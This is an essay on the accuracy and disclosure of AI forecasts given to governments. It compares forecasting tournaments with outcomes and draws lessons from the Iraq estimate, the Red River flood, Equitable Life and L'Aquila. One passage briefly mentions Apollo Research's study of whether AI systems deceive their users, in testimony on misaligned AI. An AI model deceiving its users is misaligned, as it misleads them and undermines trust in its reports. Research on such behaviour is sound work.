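Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

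Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but not more accurate than the trend rule. The simple rules benefited because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI tests. A forecaster's average score over many subjects can therefore be good even if their forecasts about AI, the subject an AI ministry cares about, are poor.

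Forecasts made a year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a set of these forecasts with the results. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated scores by about 13 percentage points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and by 20 on Cybench, a test of hacking.

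*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. Most forecasters expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of three hours, measured at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026, but the systems reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment.

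Todd judges that superforecasters and the public were the most mistaken, that AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This agrees with the tournament, where experts also did better than superforecasters on AI. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare and didn't calculate a score for each group. The outcomes of many questions are also correlated, so a year of fast progress made nearly every cautious forecaster wrong at once, and their errors are closer to a single piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

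Some people had expected AI progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had written with three others. In February they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. They graded their own work, and a scenario has no probability to score, but their review is a published answer to the eighth question. The senators who heard Kokotajlo's 50% estimate in September could have used it.

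Errors in AI forecasts haven't been consistent enough to correct as weather services correct their models, by measuring the usual error and adjusting for it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis showing that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the website Metaculus had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Lowering economic forecasts in response would have made forecasts of AI revenue in 2026 less accurate.

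### One forecast that governments received

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gave governments a forecast that can already be checked. It reported that experts in the first LEAP survey, in mid-2025, saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on "undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems" by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

LEAP asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach by 1 January 2028 and by 1 January 2031 on Tiers 1 to 3 of Epoch AI's problems, which are sorted by difficulty. About a quarter of the problems in these tiers are near the level of a top undergraduate or an olympiad contestant, half need serious graduate-level knowledge, and the rest need a specialist. The safety report's main text called the problems "undergraduate-level", which was wrong for most of them. The report's technical supplement describes the same mix of levels as Epoch AI. An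 official who relied on the main text would have thought the forecast milestone was less impressive than it was.

The score used to judge the forecast must also cover the same tiers as the question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added later and that LEAP's question excludes. The figures to use are Todd's, because he compares them with his own answer to the LEAP question. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed 55% at least 15 months before the date by which experts gave it a 50% chance of doing so, and passed 75% more than four years before the corresponding date.

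The result is unlikely to change. The question is about the highest score reached by each date, so a later, weaker model can't lower it. If Epoch AI has revised problems in the first three tiers, the rules call for a test on the original set from April 2025. The score might differ somewhat on that set, but it would have to be 19 points lower to fall below 75%.

The Brier score is not informative here, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The two thresholds also amount to one surprise, because AI that scores 94% passes both. The panel's spread of answers is more useful. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for the end of 2030, so by September 2026 the best AI system had already passed the median forecasts of about three-quarters of the panel. The safety report gave only the medians, so readers could not see how much the experts disagreed.

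It also gave an outdated starting point, citing a recent score of about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5, although the best score had reached about 40% by the end of 2025. An official reading it in February would have thought AI had 30 points to go before reaching 55%, when the real gap was about 15. The best score had been 19% in April 2025, and a straight line from there through the year-end score reaches 55% in June 2026 and about 62% by mid-September. Even that projection was far too low, but it would have given the official a year and a half more warning than the experts' median did. The line is easy to draw in hindsight, but it needed only a current score, which is why an information date matters so much in this field.

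LEAP's forecasts of a more dramatic result also look too low. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems at the time. According to Todd, who had given 7%, AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the result stands, a 10% forecast scores 0.81, though events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten.

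The question shows how wording can make a forecasting record misleading. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and some panel members gave low probabilities partly for that reason. If the question requires official recognition, those members could score well for 2027 even if the solution proves correct. The panel dropped another question, on AI in schools, because members had read it in opposite ways.

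### From near questions to distant ones

There is little evidence that people who are good at forecasting next year's AI will also be good at forecasting AI in 2040. On FrontierMath, forecasts were almost exactly right one year ahead but far too low over the longer horizon, although not all of the forecasters were the same people in both cases.

The best long-range evidence comes from outside AI. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Philip Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined expert forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where expertise had not helped at short range. This suggests that short-range forecasting skill on a subject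 has some value at longer range. But the study deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, so its findings may not apply to AI, which changes faster.

The 2022 tournament found that near-term accuracy was unrelated to people's views on existential risk, so it can't yet show who was right about that risk. The next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, both groups will score badly, the superforecasters with 0.98 and the experts with 0.83. Only five AI experts answered that question, so their median could easily have been different with another five.

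Policymakers can check whether forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, compared the participants' answers with each other. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070. The mistake is small, but the superforecasters had excellent records on short-range questions. It appeared within a single survey that worded the same event in different ways, so similar consistency checks would be easy to add to any forecast that goes to a government.

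To avoid waiting for outcomes, forecasting researchers have scored long-range forecasts against other people's forecasts, as the tournament did for its distant questions. This gives participants a reason to take care, but it rewards agreement, and the whole group may be wrong, as LEAP's panel was about FrontierMath.

Forecasts of the gravest risks have no track record. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledged that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for distant ones. Large collections of forecasts don't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events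 happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, and an official trusts them equally. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that was about 90% if the 1% forecast was right and 99% if the 0.1% forecast was. The official should now favour the more optimistic forecaster by only about 52 to 48, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

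## When forecasts failed the officials who used them

Scores show how often a forecaster has been wrong, but not what information was lost before a forecast reached its reader. The best evidence of such losses comes from inquiries into serious failures, when investigators can read the drafts and question the people who wrote them. Governments rarely investigate a careless forecast that happens to come true, so inquiries can't show how often the same omissions do no harm.

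### Iraq's weapons, 2002

In September 2002, as Congress debated war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. These estimates normally take months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion in March 2003, American investigators found no significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

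The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the classified estimate with the White Paper that the agencies published three days later. The White Paper left out much of the dissent and doubt in the classified estimate.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" Iraq has some | Iraq has some, and could potentially use them against the American homeland |
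| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably a few hundred metric tons |
| Aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy | Most agencies think they are for enriching uranium; the Department of Energy thinks they probably are not | Most specialists think they are for enriching uranium; some do not |
| Small drones | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts think they are probably meant to deliver biological weapons |

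The Department of Energy employed the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence was mainly responsible for analysing drones. Readers of the White Paper could not tell that these specialists were the ones who disagreed.

The editors gave fairly ordinary reasons for the changes. One official had told the drafter to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whether the paper would appear under the agencies' name. He thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear that the statements were assessments. The council that produced the estimate also avoided publicly describing disputes between agencies, because Iraq might learn from them which cover stories sounded plausible.

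The classified estimate had serious faults too. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel the President had appointed, the agencies stated twice in the estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew less about it than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all their information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officers came to doubt him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell.

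The commission also criticised "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, analysts wrote that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile within the past year. They inferred this from satellite images of what they took to be chemical weapons shipments, but a postwar review concluded that the activity was not chemical weapons shipments. If each of three steps in an argument has an 80% chance of being right, given that the previous ones are, the conclusion has only a 51% chance. Uncertainty compounds in the same way when an AI risk estimate rests on an AI timeline, which in turn rests on an extrapolated trend in test results.

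Even the agreement between agencies was misleading. Without the tubes, the CIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were for something else but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other purchases. Each agency had rejected the other's reasoning, yet both counted towards the majority in the estimate.

Congress responded in December 2004 with the law that led to today's standards for analysts. The agencies also began requiring intelligence collectors to check the reliability of their sources before the material went into an estimate. The box explaining the terms for likelihood and confidence followed in 2005. Marchio recounts in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that Mark Lowenthal, who had asked for the explanation, later wondered whether policymakers ever read it.

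Few of the rules were new. Thomas Fingar, the first official in charge of applying them, describes most of them as repackaged long-standing practice in *From Mandate to Results* (2024), and Marchio traces many to the 1970s. The analysts of 2002 had therefore neglected methods their profession already taught. The reforms mainly made these methods compulsory across the agencies, with joint training and regular evaluation.

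Better wording might not have prevented the war. Many of the analysts told the Senate committee's staff that more time would not have changed their main conclusions. The White House had also asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before the senators requested an estimate. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later Senate report that found some of the administration's claims went beyond what the agencies had told it. Both earlier inquiries found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements, although the commission thought some analysts expected dissent to be unwelcome.

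### The Red River flood, 1997

In February 1997, after very heavy snow, the National Weather Service warned towns along the Red River to expect serious flooding. It forecast that the river at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, would peak at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if the usual amount did. The river peaked at 54.35 feet on 21 April.

Both figures were projections, one assuming no precipitation and the other an average amount. The 1.5-foot gap between them reflected only that difference, and did not account for a wetter spring than usual or for error in the model. Side by side, the figures looked like a range, and KVRR's *Flood Forecasting Still A Challenge Since Historic 1997 Flood & Fire* calls them one.

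Forecasters had reason to expect large errors. According to the National Weather Service's own survey, the peak was 5.55 feet above the previous record, so that record was 48.8 feet. The forecast of 49 feet was therefore slightly higher than anything they had measured there in the twentieth century, and they had no comparable flood to help them check how high that much water would rise.

The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that past forecasts implied a margin of error of about nine feet either way. He puts the levees' limit at 51 feet and the chance of the river overtopping them at about 35%. Athenium's *Extreme Weather Moments Red River Flood* (2020), a company's account, puts the limit at 52 feet. If the nine feet is a 90% range and the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of overtopping is about 36% for a 51-foot levee and 29% for a 52-foot one.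 With either number, the city would have known that its defences could well fail.

Roger Pielke Jr. found in *Who Decides?* (1999) that people had read the 49-foot forecast for the 1997 Red River flood in different ways. Some took it as exact, some as a maximum, and others added their own margin. According to Prairie Public's *1997 Red River Flood Part 7* (2007), the Weather Service did not officially change the forecast until the river reached 49 feet on 16 April, five days before the peak.

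The flood forced about 50,000 people from their homes, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). The National Weather Service estimated the damage in and around the two cities at $3.6 billion and attributed no deaths directly to the flooding.

Afterwards the Weather Service changed how it forecasts floods and how it describes the uncertainty in those forecasts. Its director of strategic planning told reporters that forecasters now stressed uncertainty more and used the flood as a case study, according to MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007). The Weather Service also now publishes the probability that a river will exceed various heights over a season.

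The outlook was more accurate at the other forecast points on the river, where the peaks came within one or two feet of it. The National Weather Service reported that the US Army Corps of Engineers used an early version to obtain $8 million for flood defences. *Caveant admonitus ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a scholarly review, identifies breakdowns at every stage of the warning system, from collecting data to acting on the forecast. Nobody knows whether a city that had heard "40 to 58 feet" would have built higher levees, bought more flood insurance or dismissed the forecast as useless.

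### Equitable Life

Equitable Life, a British insurer owned by its policyholders, sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate. A customer who retired could turn their savings into a yearly income at a rate fixed in the contract, even if the market offered less. These guarantees became expensive when interest rates fell in the 1990s.

Equitable avoided the cost by cutting the final bonus of anyone who used the guarantee. Suppose a customer had £100,000, including the bonus, and the guaranteed rate was 10% and the market rate was 8%. The guarantee should have produced £10,000 a year. Equitable would reduce the bonus until the fund was worth £80,000, which at 10% yields £8,000, the same as without the guarantee.

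The company's finances thus depended on the assumption that it could lawfully do this. Executives chose the policy in 1983 but did not tell the board until 1993 or the policyholders until 1995, according to *Key findings from the Penrose Report*, Professional Adviser's summary of the official inquiry by the Scottish judge Lord Penrose.

Regulators had little chance of seeing the problem in the company's figures. The Geneva Association (2016), an insurance research body, found that Equitable had assets of £34 billion and met the minimum capital requirements. But Equitable recorded no liability for the guarantees until 1998, and neither its published accounts nor its returns to regulators showed how weak it was. Penrose wrote of "valuation practices of dubious actuarial merit". For part of the 1990s, one man was both the company's chief executive and its appointed actuary, the person legally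 responsible for monitoring its solvency.

In July 2000 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Equitable had to honour the guarantees. This left it £1.5 billion short, The Independent reported in *FSA accuses itself of inaction over downfall of Equitable Life*. The company stopped taking new customers that December and cut the value of existing policies the following July.

Penrose's criticisms led the government to commission a review of the whole profession by the economist Sir Derek Morris. The interim findings, announced in HM Treasury's *Morris Review* (2004), included too little transparency in actuaries' advice and too little challenge from the pension trustees and insurance boards who relied on it. The final report in 2005 did not question the integrity of most actuaries. But Morris found that their standards were weak or ambiguous and that nobody was actively checking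 whether members complied, and he noted a perception that commercial interests had influenced those standards, according to an account from the Society of Actuaries (2012).

According to the pensions magazine IPE, Morris also proposed that an actuary should advise both a pension fund's trustees and its sponsoring employer only if all three agreed that there was no material conflict of interest. The Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006) records that the main change came in April 2006, when outside bodies took over standard-setting. One body set the technical standards, and another supervised the profession.

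The assumption about bonuses was plausible enough that a High Court judge accepted the company's position in 1999, before higher courts rejected it. The failure was not telling the board, policyholders and regulators how much depended on the assumption. Even full disclosure might not have saved the company, because it had paid out nearly all its yearly earnings in bonuses and kept little in reserve. Penrose also blamed non-executive directors and several regulators, so the case can't show how much difference a better actuarial standard alone would have made.

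### L'Aquila, 2009

Small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when Italy's Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts there for 31 March 2009. Residents were anxious, partly because a local technician claimed he could predict earthquakes from radon gas. In a phone call that was later made public, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to calm people.

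Bernardo De Bernardinis, his deputy, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject this reasoning because small earthquakes release very little of the energy of a large one, and a cluster of them makes a large one somewhat more likely in the following days. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a major earthquake unlikely in the short term without ruling it out, but residents mostly heard the reassurance.

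Six days later, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Relatives testified that victims who used to leave their homes after a tremor had stayed indoors that night because of what they had heard.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors argued that the seven had assessed the risk poorly and falsely reassured the public, though many scientists abroad protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six experts but only reduced the sentence of De Bernardinis, the official who had cited them when speaking to the public, to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

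The reform began long before the verdicts. The Civil Protection Department appointed an international commission of geoscientists, which met in L'Aquila five weeks after the earthquake and issued its recommendations that October. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) distinguishes a prediction, which says that an earthquake will or will not happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. The commission found no reliable way to make short-term predictions. Forecasts were possible, though, because earthquakes cluster in time and place. It recommended that:

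- the public should have open access to short-term probabilities that are authoritative, scientific, consistent and timely;
- experts should review the forecasting systems and update them regularly;
- scientists should test every model against past earthquakes and keep testing it against new ones;
- governments should decide in advance which probabilities trigger which alerts, after weighing costs and benefits.

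The commission admitted that low probabilities are hard to use. The chance of a large earthquake can rise a hundredfold or more during a cluster and still remain below 1% a day. Under the cost–loss rule, a 0.5% chance justifies only precautions that cost less than 0.5% of the loss. Evacuating a city would rarely qualify, but checking escape routes or sleeping in a sturdier building might. Peresan (2012) likewise argues in *Operational earthquake forecast/prediction* that a forecast's usefulness depends on the whole range of possible responses, from better preparation to evacuation.

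Italian scientists had a first official earthquake forecasting system by 2014. Nobody knows how many people would have slept elsewhere if the department had announced "a small chance, but much higher than usual". The trials may also have led experts to avoid giving public advice, which would leave officials worse informed.

### How the failures compare

In all four cases, someone knew the missing information beforehand. The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes, the Weather Service had its record of past errors, Equitable's executives knew who was paying for the guarantees, and Boschi had stated his caveat at the meeting. Disclosing these facts would have required almost no further research.

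Much of the information disappeared when somebody shortened or simplified a forecast for another audience, as in the White Paper and the television interview. A standard therefore needs to apply to whoever writes the summary as well as to the full technical report, and the original forecasters need a chance to correct the summary.

The remedies differ, because only Grand Forks clearly needed a wider range. A range would have done little for the Iraq estimate, since analysts who were nearly sure would have given a narrow one. Their readers needed to know how few sources there were and which specialists disagreed. At Equitable, unlike at the Weather Service, the people who made the assumption benefited from keeping quiet about it, so outside supervision mattered more than better wording.

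Scientists and officials in L'Aquila needed a clearer division of labour. Officials wanted to know whether residents should worry, a question that involves both the probability of an earthquake and a judgement about what people should do. Scientists can estimate the probability, but a public authority has to decide on the precautions and take responsibility for them.

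## What AI forecasts given to governments disclose

Officials in Grand Forks and L'Aquila lacked information that somebody else already had. The same is often true of officials who receive AI forecasts, because forecasters have published much of the missing information in a different document.

Two of the five examples in this section are scientific assessments for governments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses what AI may be able to do by 2030 in section 1.3. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created, released its *Preliminary Report* in July. The report's UN web page offers the executive summary in six languages but the full text only in English and French, so many officials will probably read only the summary.

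The other three come from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They are Kokotajlo's five-minute talk to the Senate subcommittee, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), and an August 2026 blog post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). *AI 2027* was written for the general public, but US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

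The table puts the eight questions to all five. The testimony column covers the talk, not the written statement.

| Question | Safety report, section 1.3 | UN panel's summary | Senate talk | *AI 2027* | August 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The chair, with named writers | The panel's 40 named members | Kokotajlo | Five named authors | Three named authors, each with their own forecast |
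| What exactly, and by when? | Broad scenarios for 2030; a few dated test scores | Days- or weeks-long tasks "soon" | Automated AI research by the end of 2028, loosely defined | Dated events, many of them measurable | A defined milestone |
| On what assumptions? | A pathway for each scenario | The current trend continues | None | In separate research papers | Stated, with values |
| Range or probability? | None for the scenarios; medians for narrower questions | None | One probability | None in the introduction until November 2025 | Dates at 10%, 50% and 90% |
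| Evidence, and how good? | Yes, with a list of gaps | In general terms | Little on how he reached 50% | Sources and methods | Yes, with each method's weaknesses |
| What changed? | Recent developments, in general terms | Not applicable to a first report | Nothing | Not applicable | Yes, with charts |
| What interests? | Affiliations; asterisks mark companies' research | Donors appear only in the full report | Past and present employers | The authors' backgrounds | Possible bias in choosing inputs |
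| Past forecasts? | One general sentence | Not applicable | One, on a different subject | An earlier scenario, from 2021 | Yes, scored |

Of the five, the blog post answers the questions best, although it is the only one not written for officials or a wide public. The talk to senators leaves out most of what the post contains.

### Two scientific assessments

Bengio and colleagues worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to describe four ways AI could develop by 2030.

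| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but makes errors and needs a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer computer tasks but is poor at learning new skills | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
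| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks that take people a month | The steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

All four scenarios are described as plausible, with no probabilities attached. The stated reason is that experts agreed little on which path is most likely. Readers from more than 30 countries might also have given any number more weight than it deserved. But "plausible" has no defined meaning here and could cover a 5% chance as well as a 40% one. A ranking, or a statement that the experts had tried and failed to rank the scenarios, would have given officials more information.

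The report also gives officials no criteria for ruling out any of its scenarios. In the first, AI's abilities stay largely unchanged after 2025. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and that the length of these tasks was doubling every seven months. At that pace, AI systems would reach three-hour tasks in 18 months. By Benjamin Todd's count, they did so in April 2026, two months after the report's publication, which makes a stall at the 2025 level much less plausible.

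Part of that error came from an old starting point, as with the report's FrontierMath forecast. The report's technical supplement gives a horizon of 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate and lists the date only as 2025. The RAND study found a horizon of nearly five hours for a leading model in December 2025.

Some figures also differ within the same section. According to the box of key information at the start, the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but according to the main text a page later, it could grow roughly 3,000-fold by then if the trend continues. Both figures fit growth of five times a year. The box apparently covers three years of growth (5³ = 125) and the main text five (5⁵ = 3,125), but the box doesn't give a starting year. A ministry that used the wrong figure to plan electricity supplies could be off by a factor of 24.

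When Bengio and colleagues give probabilities, they leave out details that would help a reader judge them. In a small pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% if AI systems outperformed people on month-long research projects, but they don't specify which group. The figure presumably belongs to the superforecasters, since it is lower than the experts' original estimate. They also omit the number of participants.

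The section is much better at disclosing the quality of its evidence. It lists what researchers don't know, including how test scores relate to performance in real work and how much AI will speed up AI research. Asterisks in its citations show how much of the evidence comes from AI companies. The section is weaker on its own forecasting record. Bengio and colleagues write that developments since January 2025 have largely been consistent with the rapid progress outlined in the first edition, but they don't compare particular forecasts with results.

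The UN panel's summary contains even fewer numbers about the future. The panel reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It could easily have replaced "soon" with dates. If the trend continued from five-hour tasks in December 2025, AI would reach tasks of four working weeks in August 2027 at four months per doubling, or in November 2028 at seven.

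The summary also warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives no time frame and no likelihood, even in words, so an official could use the warning to justify almost any policy, including inaction.

The panel handles revision better. It commits to updating the assessment and plans another annual report before a UN meeting in May 2027. If the next report dates its projections, readers can compare the two reports.

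Officials should not treat the two assessments as independent confirmation of each other. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised on the safety report and are members of the UN panel. Both assessments apparently rely on METR's time-horizon data. This overlap doesn't make either assessment wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence.

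### Companies, think tanks and other witnesses

In its March 2025 advice on AI policy, Anthropic told the White House science office to expect "powerful AI" around late 2026 or early 2027, which it defined as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone on long tasks. This definition is much clearer than "human-level AI", and the dates are near enough to check. But Anthropic gave no probability, so officials could not tell how much later it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had introduced the term in an October 2024 essay, writing that such AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer.

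Officials reading the submission also could not know who would decide whether the forecast had come true. AI systems have since produced mathematical results that would make a human researcher famous, but they still fail at some easier tasks. If Anthropic claims success in a few months, both that claim and a critic's denial could be reasonable.

Other witnesses have given officials measurements and left them to draw their own conclusions about the future. Marius Hobbhahn, who testified at the same hearing as Kokotajlo, leads Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their users. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development,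 up from under 1% in February.

Senators can check such figures more easily than a forecast, but they may still extrapolate them badly. The 26% share can't grow by the same factor again, because it would exceed 100%. Senators would also need to know what Anthropic counts as "leading" research, since the company both defined the measure and supplied the data. A witness who presents a steep trend to lawmakers invites them to extend it, and could at least say how far they can safely do so.

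In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less understanding of how much this would accelerate AI or what risks it would pose. The finding gives no date or likelihood for full automation.

A RAND witness's testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee is one useful model for disclosure. Its opening footnotes state that the opinions are the author's own, that RAND checks the quality of its publications, and that it avoids conflicts of interest through staff training and project screening. These are facts about the institution, so a senator doesn't learn whether the witness owns shares in an AI company. Any research organisation could copy the footnotes and add that information.

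### *AI 2027* and its authors' dates

The scenario *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and they included many figures that could later be checked. They also cited Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and restrictions on chip exports. They acknowledged that it got many things wrong.

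Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as its authors' expected date for superhuman AI. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened.

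The most likely year and the median can be far apart when an event might come much later than expected but can't come much earlier. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 22% for 2027, 16% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 42% for later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and there is a 68% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. An official who hears "our most likely year is 2027" could easily miss this.

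The authors had disclosed the difference. Scott Alexander, one of them, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In a forum discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, another author explained that the scenario was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes. According to the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an early milestone in the story, was 2030.

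A scenario needs definite dates to be readable, and a title with a range in it would have attracted fewer readers. But the authors' medians could have appeared in one line under the title, where officials who never read forum discussions would have seen them.

The project has since published and explained its revisions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Later posts moved the date earlier. The project calls this milestone *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

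| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| 30 September 2026, to the Senate | AI does "the whole research process" | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027 |

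The explanations show how much of a revision comes from data and how much from judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change, including new test results and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of task that he thought an AI would need to complete before it could replace programmers, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that judgement removed about 1.6 doublings and moved the date about six months earlier.

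### What the senators heard

In the five minutes he had, Kokotajlo gave the senators a date and a probability, and he distinguished his own estimate from his team's view that automated research "could happen any year now". This is more than the UN panel's summary discloses.

His 50% matches the probability he gave in August for a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his forecast had not changed, as far as the two can be compared. But a listener who looked him up could have found the November 2027 date for automated coding and concluded that he had pushed his forecast back by a year.

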